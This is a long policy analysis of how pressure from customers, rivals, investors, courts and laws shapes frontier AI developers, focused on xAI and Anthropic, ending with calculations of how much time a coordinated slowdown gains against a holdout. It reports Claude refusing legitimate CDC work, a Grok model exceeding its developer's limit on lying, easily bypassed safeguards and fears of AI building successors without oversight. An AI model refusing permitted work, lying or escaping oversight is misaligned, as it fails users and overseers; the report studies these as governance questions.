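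Anthropic kept its two limits throughout, but it had given up its other restrictions during the negotiations, so the department's bargaining power did loosen some of the company's rules. Since the department had contracts with three competitors at the time, it is hard to separate the effect of its size as a customer from the effect of competition.

### The two court rulings

Judges have since reached opposite conclusions about the department's motive. On 27 August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California struck down one of the two designations and blocked the wider bans. It found the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for publicly criticising it. The court said the department was free to choose another supplier, and concluded from the government's arguments that accepting the terms on 27 February would not have spared Anthropic.

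On 25 September, a panel of the U.S. Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit voted 2–1 in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) to uphold the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law with a broader definition of supply chain risk. The majority found that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term the department considered essential, not for its views. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes the majority's concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

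If the California court is right about the motive, the dispute was partly over public criticism, which makes it a poorer test of what happens to a supplier with strict terms than if the appeals court is right and the dispute was over the terms themselves.

The appeals ruling also makes it riskier for the next supplier to refuse. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes dissenting judge Karen Henderson's warning that Anthropic's replacement would have to agree to the secretary's demands or risk the same designation. With that power, the department can threaten unwilling suppliers, so it depends less on finding one as willing as xAI.

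For now, the department can exclude Claude from its supply chain, but the California order blocks the government-wide ban and the wider ban on contractors. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably agree.

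### Whether a company should limit a government's lawful uses

The main argument against such limits is democratic. Voters can remove a government, and courts and legislators can restrain it, but voters have no such control over Anthropic's board. Hegseth accused the company of trying to seize a veto over military operations. Another objection is practical. A senior official told Axios that the two forbidden categories contained so many grey areas that the department would have to negotiate individual uses. Michael said Anthropic had proposed that the department call it in real time to ask for an exception, which would work poorly during a battle.

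Anthropic's lawyers answered that the government could buy something else, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). A company that refuses to sell a product for one purpose still leaves the government free to pursue that purpose by other means. A manufacturer may also know better than its customer where the product fails, which is a good reason for Anthropic to withhold Claude from autonomous weapons, at least until Claude becomes more reliable.

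Surveillance is a harder case, because Anthropic's objection was partly a judgement about what the law ought to forbid. Legislators have a better claim than Anthropic to decide that, but they may be slow. In a brief supporting Anthropic, two civil liberties organisations argued that existing law does not adequately protect people in the United States from AI analysis of the enormous datasets that agencies hold (ACLU and CDT, 2026).

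If several good suppliers will do the work, Anthropic's refusal takes little away from elected officials, but it also protects few people from surveillance. The refusal offers real protection if Claude is the only adequate model, but Anthropic then holds something close to a veto, and the argument that the government can buy elsewhere is at its weakest. This is a reason to put the most important limits into law, where they would bind the department whichever model it used.

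### Businesses and consumers

There is much less evidence that other customers choose a supplier for its looser rules. According to the California district court, one Anthropic partner with a contract worth millions of dollars a year switched to a competing model for its work with the US Food and Drug Administration, but it did so because of the government's bans. The court did not name the new supplier. More than a hundred business customers also contacted Anthropic, worried about the consequences of being associated with it.

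A customer can also get a limit changed without switching suppliers. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, which refused some of its prompts. Anthropic worked with the agency and its partners to allow the work. A competitor with fewer limits may give a customer more bargaining power in such a case, but the agency had a good argument regardless, because the refusals were blocking legitimate work.

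The clearest consumer demand for Grok's looser rules was for the sexualised images of early 2026. But many of the people making them were already on X, so this is weak evidence that anyone left another chatbot for Grok. There is also no good count of buyers who left Grok because of its failures.

Most businesses probably gain little from a supplier that allows what stricter ones forbid. A bank that wants help with customer letters has no use for autonomous weapons or fake nudes, so it will choose a supplier mainly on price, quality and the risk of embarrassment. Looser rules would matter more to the bank if they meant fewer mistaken refusals, but a strict supplier can reduce those too without permitting anything dangerous.

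## What can raise the standard of the least careful developer

If a risk depends on the least careful developer, making that developer more careful reduces it more than extra care from all the others. Ordinary customers are unlikely to bring this about. In xAI's case, the pressure has come from rival researchers, investors and governments. Its effect on what the company publishes is clearer than its effect on what the company releases.

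### Criticism from rival researchers

Soon after xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, two safety researchers at competing companies criticised it on X. Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist working at OpenAI, wrote that he had been reluctant to comment on a competitor but that xAI's conduct was "completely irresponsible". Al-Sibai describes his complaints in *OpenAI and Anthropic Are Horrified by Elon Musk’s “Reckless” and “Completely Irresponsible” Grok Scandal*. xAI had published no system card, and it was unclear whether Grok had received any safety training. Barak also thought Grok's "companion mode" amplified the emotional dependence that chatbots already cause. He added that even DeepSeek's R1 at least sometimes needed a jailbreak.

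Samuel Marks of Anthropic called the launch "reckless". He conceded that Google and OpenAI had problems of their own, but said they at least did some testing of their models before release and documented the results, while xAI had done neither. He was right about the documentation, but xAI may have done some testing, given the results it published in August.

The safety framework that xAI finished on 20 August is poor evidence that such criticism works, because xAI had promised it in February and was already two months late when Barak and Marks wrote. The system cards are better evidence. xAI had never published one before the criticism, and it then published one for each of its next three models by the day of release. But the MechaHitler posts in the same month as the criticism had caused far more public anger than two researchers could, and nobody can separate the two effects. The improvement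 also didn't last, as xAI published the cards for Grok 4.20 and Grok 4.5 after releasing the models.

Critics could embarrass xAI into publishing test results, but this pressure did not make the company act on them. xAI released Grok Code Fast 1 even though its own model card showed that the model exceeded the limit on lying.

Criticism of this kind may have a slower legal effect. Wildeford explains in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety* that courts often decide whether a company was negligent by looking at what similar companies do. A safety practice that is common in an industry can become the standard of reasonable care, even if some companies ignore it. Careful developers can therefore raise a careless developer's legal duties by keeping up their own practices, and lower them by giving those practices up. But someone has to be harmed first, and then persuade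 a court that the missing precaution would have prevented the harm.

### Investors and the sale of SpaceX shares

In May 2026, while SpaceX was preparing to go public, two former OpenAI employees and several nonprofits wrote to prospective investors about xAI. WIRED reported that the two, former safety researcher Steven Adler and former policy adviser Page Hedley, had just founded Guidelight AI Standards, which helped write the letter. Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, Encode AI and the Midas Project also signed it.

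The letter argued that xAI carried "unpriced risks". A developer with weak safeguards can expect more lawsuits and tighter regulation, and may have to spend heavily to catch up. The signatories cited a Washington Post report that only "two or three" people were working on safety at xAI in January. They wanted SpaceX to state whether xAI would keep developing frontier models and, if so, to publish a safety and governance plan.

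SpaceX had already disclosed some of this. In April, Reuters' *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market access* (2026) reported that a draft prospectus warned SpaceX could lose access to some markets. The amended version, SpaceX's *S-1/A* of June, lists "sycophancy" and "AI deception" among the risks of its AI and social media business. It warns that AI laws in the European Union, California and New York could delay new systems or force SpaceX to change "less constrained modes". It also warns that Grok's "Spicy" image mode and "Unhinged" voice mode could lead to exploitative images, lawsuits and a backlash from advertisers.

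None of this committed SpaceX to changing either mode. A risk warning protects a company legally by telling buyers about a danger, and the company can then leave that danger in place.

Investors did not seem deterred. SpaceX listed on 12 June and raised $75 billion, the most it had reportedly hoped for. Four days later, a shareholder group complained to the US Securities and Exchange Commission that the company's IPO filing had left out the departure of xAI's co-founders, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). Shortly before the listing, the Council of Institutional Investors (2026), which represents pension funds and other large shareholders, had objected that new shareholders would have little say in how SpaceX was run. An investor who dislikes xAI's safety record can sell the shares but has little prospect of outvoting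 Musk.

xAI did publish a new safety framework on 30 June, which goes some way towards the plan the letter asked for. But the framework follows the European code of practice, and the European Commission gained the power to fine developers on 2 August. The law is a likelier reason for it than the letter.

Hiring more safety staff would not have strained the budget. Fifty researchers at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, about 0.4% of the $12.7 billion that SpaceX's AI division spent on buildings, chips and other capital goods in 2025. Waiting for their results before each release would probably cost the company more than their salaries.

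Investors also care mainly about losses that fall on the company. In August SpaceX set aside $354 million for lawsuits it expected to lose or settle, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). That sum covers the whole business, so it doesn't measure what Grok has cost. It equals about 1.9% of SpaceX's 2025 revenue, enough for a shareholder to notice. But shareholders can lose no more than their shares are worth, however much a catastrophe harms other people, so even a perfectly informed stock market would give too little weight to that risk.

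### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, turns part of the Seoul commitments into law. A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious incidents. The law also protects employees who report dangers, but it lets each company set its own thresholds. According to *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025), lobbying by the technology industry weakened the bill before it passed. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) imposes similar duties and is due to take effect in January 2027.

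The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce severe risks and report serious incidents. A company can show that it complies by signing the code of practice. In July 2025 xAI signed only the code's chapter on safety and security, not the other two, on transparency and copyright. It still has legal duties on both subjects but must show another way that it meets them. Companies that sign the safety chapter must give the EU's AI Office an unredacted copy of their framework, so European officials may be able to see thresholds that xAI leaves out of the public version.

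The table compares the maximum fines with SpaceX's revenue for 2025, which was $18.7 billion, or about $2.1 million an hour.

| Law | Maximum fine | Time SpaceX takes to earn it |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 28 minutes |
| New York's RAISE Act | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 28 minutes, then 84 minutes |
| EU AI Act (general-purpose models) | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | About 11 days |

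The European figure is about $560 million if the Commission counts all of SpaceX's revenue, and much less if it counts only the AI business. The American fines are too small to deter much by themselves. Suppose xAI could earn an extra $20 million by skipping a month of tests, with an even chance that California would catch it and impose one maximum fine of $1 million. The fine would cost xAI $500,000 on average, so California would have to prove 40 separate violations, at the same odds, to cancel the gain. A finding that xAI had broken the law might still hurt it in other ways, such as by helping people who sue it privately.

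xAI has gone to court against one Californian AI law, but not this one. In late 2025 it challenged AB 2013, which requires developers to publish a general summary of their training data. IAPP's *xAI v. Bonta* reports that the company relied on free speech and other constitutional rights. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues, finding that xAI had argued from "generalizations and hypotheticals", as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). xAI appealed, and in July the Knight Institute, a free speech organisation at Columbia University, filed a brief in favour of greater transparency (Knight Institute, *xAI v. Bonta*, 2026).

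California's largest action against a frontier developer has been against OpenAI. Its attorney general opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach and served the company with a subpoena in September 2026, while also monitoring whether the rest of the industry was obeying state law (California Attorney General's Office, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). In November the state sued, alleging that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). The state sued OpenAI even though its safety documents were much better than xAI's. This gives xAI a reason to prevent incidents, but a lawsuit that follows an incident comes too late for anyone the incident harmed.

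### When a company writes its own legal duties

Suppose three developers each release a model that lies on 45% of a test's questions. The first has promised in its framework not to release any model that lies on more than 20%. The second has set its limit at 50%, and the third has set none. Under a law that only requires companies to keep their own promises, the first developer would be the only one punished, even though it set the strictest limit.

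xAI has been in both the second and the third position. If it had released Grok Code Fast 1 a few months later, with SB 53 in force, breaking its own limit on lying could have been illegal. Since June 2026 its public framework has contained no such limit, so the same result would break no rule that outsiders can see. There is no evidence that xAI removed the number for this reason. But any company's lawyers could see the advantage, and SB 53 lets a developer weaken its framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification.

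Gallagher identifies three gaps in these laws: they set few requirements for what a framework contains, no independent party checks whether the company followed it, and nothing stops the company from weakening it. She concludes that self-written rules "will converge on the weakest rules". That may be true of the documents companies submit to satisfy the law, but it is less true of their conduct, since Anthropic keeps a more detailed voluntary policy alongside the thin one it submits.

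Gallagher credits the policy analyst Dean Ball with the reply that SB 53's flexibility is arguably a strength, because the technology changes too fast for legislators to choose the best standards. xAI's history supports this. Grok 4 far exceeded the virology threshold that xAI's draft framework had suggested five months earlier. If legislators had written such a figure into law, the test would have been obsolete before the end of the year.

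On this view, the main purpose of SB 53 is to produce evidence for later laws. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, describes the arrangement, in which companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and government bodies check the claims. According to the report, California still has to strengthen the checking by building up independent evaluation and making sure it receives enough information about serious incidents. New York and Illinois have already followed California's model.

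Legislators can also require a framework to cover certain subjects without setting the numerical limits. That seems to have worked on xAI, which added several internal checks when it rewrote its framework for SB 53. A law could further require every framework to state a measurable threshold, which would at least have kept xAI's limits public.

Gallagher prefers that companies not write the standards themselves. In the United States, an expert nonprofit overseen by a federal regulator writes the accounting rules, and no public company writes the rules for its own audit. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed a similar system for AI, in which the government would set the required outcomes and licensed private bodies would compete to develop methods for achieving them. Developers might choose the most lenient body, so the government would need to withdraw licences from lax ones. No such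 institution exists yet. In March 2026 the White House recommended overriding state AI laws without proposing any federal requirement for safety frameworks, which would have removed even the weak American rules described here.

General consumer protection laws apply regardless of what a company has promised, so they do not have this weakness. Two states used them in November 2026 to sue Musk's companies over sexualised images (Scripps News, *Lawsuits allege Musk’s Grok AI had 'spicy mode' built to produce nudity*, 2026).

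### Promises that rivals can enforce

*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models a system in which companies choose whether to make a safety promise but face a penalty if they break it. Two developers race for a large prize over many rounds. Unlike safe development, unsafe development costs nothing, and it is faster (speed *s*, compared with 1), but a winner that used it may suffer a disaster and lose everything.

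Whether anybody needs to intervene depends on the probability of that disaster. If *s* is 1.5, there are three cases:

- Below 33% (1 − 1/*s*), both developers do better on average if both take the risk.
- Between 33% and 78%, both would do better if both were safe, but each is tempted to race.
- Above 78% (1 − 1/(3*s*)), unsafe development is so likely to ruin the winner that self-interest keeps both developers safe.

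Punishing all unsafe development helps in the middle range but does harm in the lowest, where risk-taking counts as useful innovation in the model. A regulator often cannot tell which range a new technology is in. Han and colleagues therefore let each developer decide whether to promise safety, and the promise takes effect only if both developers make it. A developer that declines can race unsafely without a penalty. If a developer promises and then cheats, its rival or an outside institution punishes it by slowing it down.

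The strategy that makes this work is to promise safety, keep the promise if the rival has made it too, and punish the rival for cheating. If the rival refuses to promise, the developer also races unsafely, so the rival gains nothing from staying out. Han and colleagues simulated a population of 100 developers that tended to copy successful strategies. This strategy came to dominate in the lower part of the middle range of risk, while developers that were safe without any promise dominated at higher risks.

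To work, punishment has to slow a cheating developer much more than the honest developer that imposes it. In the favourable case, punishment cuts the cheat's speed from 1.5 to 0.5 and the punisher's from 1 to 0.7, which puts the punisher ahead. If it instead cuts the punisher's speed by a full unit, the punisher stops while the cheat continues at 0.5, and some cheating persists.

xAI is closer to the developer that promises and cheats than to the one that openly declines, although it has kept some of its promises. The Seoul commitments contain no punishment, so they lack the part of the model that makes promises work.

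Three features of the model make it hard to apply directly. In the model, a disaster ruins only the developer that took the risk, but the worst AI disasters would hurt everyone. If the model included that wider harm, risk-taking would be worthwhile in far fewer cases, and racing unsafely against a holdout would add to the danger. The model also has only two developers. Han and colleagues expect similar results with more, but each of five companies might leave the burden of punishing to the other four. Finally, developers in the model always know when a rival has cheated. The public learned that xAI had broken its limit on lying because xAI published the figure. Punishing companies for the breaches they disclose would give them a reason to disclose less.

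### What antitrust law allows

To slow xAI down, other companies would need something to withhold from it, such as computing power, research or business partnerships. Anthropic would be badly placed to withhold anything, because it rents computing power from xAI's owner.

An agreement to punish xAI would also be legally risky. The Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds outright, such as price fixing, and weigh the benefits of most others against the harm to competition. If competitors agree to cut off another company, that is a group boycott, and a court might condemn it outright or weigh its benefits and harms, depending on its terms and the competitors' market power. Each company remains free to criticise xAI, or to decide independently not to share its research. A regulator can also impose the punishment,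 and the model then works in much the same way.

Even friendly cooperation carries some antitrust risk. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, compares four ways developers might stop work after finding a dangerous capability. A company that pauses independently faces little risk. A contract to pause together could count as an agreement to restrict output, which courts ordinarily condemn. If each company instead hired the same independent auditor and promised to pause when the auditor told it to, a court might be more willing to consider the benefits. A pause required by law would not violate antitrust law.

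*How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) argues that uncertainty about antitrust law alone can deter companies even from agreements that would survive in court. It suggests that Congress protect temporary restrictions that are tied to a specific danger and open to outside review. Companies can already ask the Department of Justice for its opinion of a particular plan, though the procedure is burdensome.

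### Review before release

In July 2026 Musk proposed that the leading developers check one another's models. He told *The Economist* that each company should give its competitors a week or two of early access to a new model, and that they should all hold a call every few weeks about safety and security. The government would step in only if a company reported a problem that the developer was not fixing. *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that Musk wanted this to begin "immediately" and said he would talk to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, despite their feud.

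Musk argued that officials rarely understand frontier models well enough to judge whether one is safe to release. Competitors do, and they have a strong incentive to look hard for faults. Grok 4.5's safeguards were easy to bypass, so a rival's security team could probably have found the weakness within a week. Early access would also let companies see each other's progress, which makes mutual restraint easier to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model of the race.

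The same rivalry could bias the reviews. A company might exaggerate a fault to delay a competitor's launch, or overlook one in the hope of a return favour. A week or two is enough time to try jailbreaks but not to run a long laboratory trial of whether a model helps people make a pathogen. Sharing unreleased models would also give competitors commercially sensitive information. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only models that were already public, and Felstead suggests that fear of regulators may have been one reason.

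None of the other leading developers appears to have publicly taken up the idea. Six of them already exchange information about threats and vulnerabilities through the Frontier Model Forum, but they do not share unreleased models there, and xAI is not a member. The White House accord that xAI and its rivals signed two months later calls for external auditors instead of reviews by competitors. Musk could have started without anyone's agreement by having xAI invite rivals to test the next Grok before its release.

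xAI has let the government test its models. WIRED reports that by May 2026 it had expanded an agreement with the White House to allow tests before public release, which the authors of the investor letter counted as an improvement. In June President Trump signed an executive order asking all AI companies to give the government voluntary oversight of unreleased models. Government testers have no product to sell and are less likely than a competitor to misuse what they learn. But because the arrangement is voluntary, xAI could hear that a model's safeguards had failed and release it anyway.

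## What a holdout does to plans that rely on industry-wide norms

Some published plans for advanced AI need only one careful developer, while others need every serious developer and several governments. A company that signs shared commitments but follows them only loosely, as xAI has done, is a much bigger problem for the plans that need everyone.

### Plans that need no agreement

The least demanding plan is for careful companies to set an example that others copy. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls this a "race to the top". Anthropic would show that a company can build AI carefully and still succeed, and companies would start competing on safety.

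Safety frameworks spread roughly this way. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies with a framework, ten of which were among the original sixteen signatories at Seoul. The other six signatories (IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral AI, Samsung Electronics, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu.ai) are not on the list.

No company's framework depended on another's, so the six missing frameworks did not undo the ten that were published. A holdout does more damage to frameworks' value as evidence. xAI published one, exceeded a limit in it and later removed the limit, so outsiders can now infer little about a company's behavior from the fact that it has a framework. Setting an example also does little to prevent misuse, because people can turn to the model with the weakest safeguards. But a holdout doesn't stop other companies from taking care with their own systems,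 and legislators can still make a tested practice compulsory, as California did.

Amodei no longer thinks setting a good example is enough. He writes that companies must also improve their models more slowly, so that work on the risks can keep up.

A developer that is ahead could delay on its own and use its lead to work on safety, as Anthropic has conditionally promised to do with its most capable models. But a holdout limits how long that delay can last. If xAI is three months behind, the leader can delay by three months before xAI catches up.

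A holdout still leaves room for a short delay, provided the leader is willing to use it. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz writes that he does not expect developers to be as reckless as possible, but doesn't expect them to be willing to "fully 'burn the lead'" very often either.

### Plans that need the main companies or their governments

In his essay, Amodei asks the leading companies to slow down together. If one stays out, the others can still slow down, but only until the holdout catches up, and they may refuse to start at all.

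A small example shows how one unreliable company can have that effect. Suppose a company values the outcome at 3 if everybody slows down and at 1 if everybody races. If it races while all the others slow, it gets 2, because it gains an advantage but also brings the danger closer for itself. If it slows while anyone else races, it gets 0. If the probability that all the others will slow is *p*, slowing is worth 3*p* on average and racing is worth 1 + *p*, so the company slows only if *p* is above one half.

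If a company has four rivals that are each 90% likely to keep their word, independently of one another, *p* is 0.9⁴, or 66%, and the company slows down. If one of the four is only 50% likely to keep its word, *p* falls to 36% and the company races, even though it trusts the other three as much as before. If the plan can work without the unreliable rival, *p* depends only on the other three, so it is 73% and the company slows down. A plan that can work without a holdout may therefore be easier to start than one that requires every company to take part.

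In the most demanding plans, such as *AI 2040: Plan A* by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and others, governments impose the slowdown, so an American company like xAI could not simply decline to take part. The US government has already held back particular models, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls, and officials made OpenAI delay the full release of GPT-5.6.

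Those measures limited who could use a model but not what a company could train. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI has warned that rules that apply only to public models may push the most advanced systems out of sight and "slow access without slowing the frontier". A government may also hesitate to restrain a developer it relies on, and the Pentagon has described Grok as vital. Even if neither problem arises, another country can be the holdout, and the US government has no authority over a laboratory in Beijing.

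### How much time a partial slowdown gains

Suppose a coalition of developers is L months ahead of the best outsider, so that the outsider reaches each level of capability L months after the coalition does. The outsider keeps making one month's progress every month. The coalition cuts its pace to a fraction k of normal. The gap then shrinks by 1 − k months each month, and the outsider catches up after

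T = L ÷ (1 − k) months.

A coalition with a six-month lead stays ahead of a holdout for twelve months if it slows to half pace (6 ÷ 0.5), and for six months if it stops completely.

Half pace seems to gain twice as much time, but it doesn't. During those twelve months the coalition makes six months' progress, which would have taken six months anyway. The time gained is the length of the slowdown minus the time the same progress would normally have taken:

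T − kT = (1 − k)T = L.

| Coalition's lead | Its pace | Outsider catches up after | Progress the coalition makes | Time gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | Full stop | 6 months | None | 6 months |
| 6 months | Half | 12 months | 6 months' worth | 6 months |
| 6 months | Three quarters | 24 months | 18 months' worth | 6 months |
| 2 months | Full stop | 2 months | None | 2 months |
| 2 months | Half | 4 months | 2 months' worth | 2 months |

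Whatever pace the coalition chooses, it cannot gain more time than its lead, but it can choose when to use that time. If it stops now, it will have only today's models to study. If it continues and stops just before a dangerous capability, it will have better models to study and better AI tools to study them with. Mowshowitz quotes a commenter who used to think slowing down was pointless, because a year's pause at GPT-2 would have changed nothing. After seeing how much AI agents speed up the best safety researchers, the commenter now thinks an extra six months "might decide how this goes". But if the coalition waits, its lead may be gone by the time it wants to use it.

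L is the coalition's lead over the most capable developer outside it, which may not be the most careless one. If Anthropic slowed down and Google did not, Google's better safety record would not give Anthropic any more time. To gain M months, a coalition needs every developer less than M months behind it to join.

By the earlier estimates, Grok was about two months behind the leaders in hacking in August 2026, and open-weight models were six or seven months behind. If Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had slowed down then without xAI, they would have gained roughly two months before another developer reached the same level of hacking skill, compared with about six if xAI had joined them. In general ability, xAI's participation would have added almost no time that month, because the open-weight model Kimi K3 was just behind Grok 4.6.

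### If the outsider reacts

The calculation assumes that the outsider neither speeds up nor learns from the leaders. Both assumptions could easily be wrong.

An outsider might speed up because customers, investors or impatient researchers leave the companies that have slowed down. If it goes 25% faster, a coalition with a six-month lead, working at half its normal pace, loses 0.75 months of lead each month, so the outsider catches up in eight months instead of twelve. The slowdown gains the coalition four months, while a full stop would last 4.8 months and gain all 4.8. The pace now matters because a longer slowdown gives the outsider more time at its higher speed.

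An outsider that learns from the leaders may slow down when they do. Suppose 40% of its progress comes from copying their methods, and this part slows as much as the leaders do. If the leaders halve their pace, the outsider's falls to 80% of normal. The gap then closes by only 0.3 months each month, so the slowdown lasts 20 months and the coalition gains ten months. But this benefit would be delayed if the outsider still had published methods and released models to copy.

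A company that joins a coordinated slowdown but secretly continues at full pace is worse than an open holdout. Suppose the coalition believes its nearest rival is six months behind, and slows to half pace for a year. One member, which starts two months behind the others, never slows down. It overtakes them after four months and is four months ahead by the end of the year. If it had refused to join, the others would have known that their lead was only two months. Given xAI's record, other developers would have good reason to insist on verification before counting it as a member.

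### Calls for the option to slow down

On 4 June 2026 Anthropic became the first leading developer to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). It disclosed that Claude was writing more than 80% of its internal code, and warned that AI might be close to building its own successors without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic wanted a pause to be possible if others joined, but it did not offer to pause alone, a promise it had dropped in February.

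Employees of several developers made a similar request on 28 July in a short statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). *Pacing the Frontier* warns that AI progress could accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the resulting systems, and that society may need "the option to buy time". But every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, so the signatories ask the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing automated AI research across the frontier.

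They were not yet asking anyone to slow down. Peter Wildeford, who had spoken to many of them, told Nolan that they don't want a pause now but want the option of one later, with a third party's support. Nolan reports that the companies want neutral guidance, backed by government, to verify a slowdown and hold them all to the same rules at the same time.

The signatories disagreed about what should come next. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that John Schulman, chief scientist of the developer Thinking Machines, would like the companies to start designing the mechanisms themselves before the government gets involved. Danny Sawyer of Google thinks deliberate pacing could do more harm than good, but signed because he would prefer a planned attempt to a panicked one.

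Axios compares the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company does better by racing whatever the others do. If that is right, a conditional offer to pause is worth very little. In the example above, a company that races while the others slow down would get, say, 4 instead of 2, so it would break its word even if it were certain that the others would keep theirs. Conditional offers make sense only if the companies would rather slow down together than get ahead while the rest hold back. That is plausible if they really fear losing control of their systems, but their public statements are poor evidence of this preference, since a company gives up nothing by calling for a pause that depends on others.

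### Who signed

Mowshowitz described SpaceX, xAI's owner, as the only company "conspicuously missing" from the signatories. However, Le360's *More than 1,200 AI workers urge US government to “deliberately pace” development* (2026), a news report from two days after publication, listed xAI among the signatories' employers.

The names support Mowshowitz's claim, at least for the first day. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a plain-text copy of the public list saved on 28 July, when it had 1,134 entries. Even the 267 anonymous signatories gave an employer.

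| Employer | Signatories on 28 July | Share of the list |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 533 | 47% |
| OpenAI | 330 | 29% |
| Google | 191 | 17% |
| Meta | 62 | 5% |
| All others, none at xAI or SpaceX | 18 | 2% |

Le360 may still be right, because 139 more people had signed by the time of its report, but it does not name or count any signatories from xAI. It also credits the statement with recommendations that are not in the text, such as a call for governments to support AI safety research, so its list of employers may not be exact either. By 2 August, 1,324 people had signed, according to Willison.

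Only a small share of employees signed at any company. Mowshowitz reprints estimates by Andrew Trask, based on staff numbers from LinkedIn, that 9.8% of Anthropic's employees had signed by the evening of 28 July, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. At Google DeepMind's rate, a company with 1,000 employees would have had about 19 signatories. The absence of any from xAI is therefore unlikely to be chance, but it doesn't prove that xAI's staff disagreed with the statement. Two of the groups behind it, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI, had warned investors about xAI two months earlier. The organisers may have had few contacts at xAI, and its employees may have been wary of signing.

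A company's staff and its leader can also disagree. Meta's chief scientist, Shengjia Zhao, signed. On the same day, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg presented widely available "personal superintelligence" as protection against a future controlled by a few companies and governments, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026). Zuckerberg has more influence over whether Meta would join a slowdown, so Meta is a possible holdout despite its 62 signatures.

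### What Musk has said

Musk controls xAI, so his opinion matters more than his employees' opinions. He signed the 2023 pause letter without expecting it to work, and the peer review he proposed in July 2026 would by itself delay a model by at most a week or two.

On 12 September he went further. Amodei published his essay at 10 a.m. Eastern time, and an hour later Musk wrote that "Dario is right". Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the essay the same day. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Musk's post shocked people who follow AI, because he had pointedly stayed out of earlier calls to slow down. (The 2023 letter is an obvious exception.)

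Nine days later SpaceX released Grok 4.7. The release did not necessarily contradict Musk's post, since the company must have trained most of the model before he wrote it, and Amodei wrote that progress would "still seem fast" under his own proposal. Musk also had not promised anything specific. At the end of the month Musk signed the White House accord, which sets no limit on speed.

Musk's post is therefore weak evidence that xAI would slow down, but it makes a refusal harder to defend. Because xAI's owner has publicly agreed that frontier AI development needs pacing, the company would have to explain why it was rejecting a particular plan.

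### The objection about China

American officials also worry about China as a holdout. Axios reports that they and the companies fear that slowing down alone would give the lead to China, where open-weight models are closing the gap. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, was among those who raised this objection to Amodei's essay. He also dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, people would know that the essay was "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election-season ploy.

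In the essay, Amodei had already accepted part of the objection. He wrote that democracies can slow down only by the length of the lead American companies have over companies in authoritarian countries, mainly China. If they slowed more than that, he argued, Chinese projects would pull ahead and create a serious national security risk. This is the same limit as in the lead calculation, with the United States as the coalition.

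The objection is therefore about how long a slowdown can last. A six-month lead allows a short one even if China never joins. But few governments would be willing to use up the whole lead and end up level with a rival. If the US government insisted on keeping three months of it, it could use only the other three for a slowdown.

The United States could try to lengthen its lead, and in July Amodei called for tighter controls on chips and on distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. If this worked, it would give the coalition more time, but it might also make China less willing to join. A deal that slowed every country equally would preserve the American lead, so Chinese suspicion is not surprising. According to the headline of TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’*, published two days after Amodei's essay, China called the proposal a "Cold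 War tactic". But one Google engineer who signed the July statement wrote that China had shown a desire to work with others on safety.

### Binding rules for everyone

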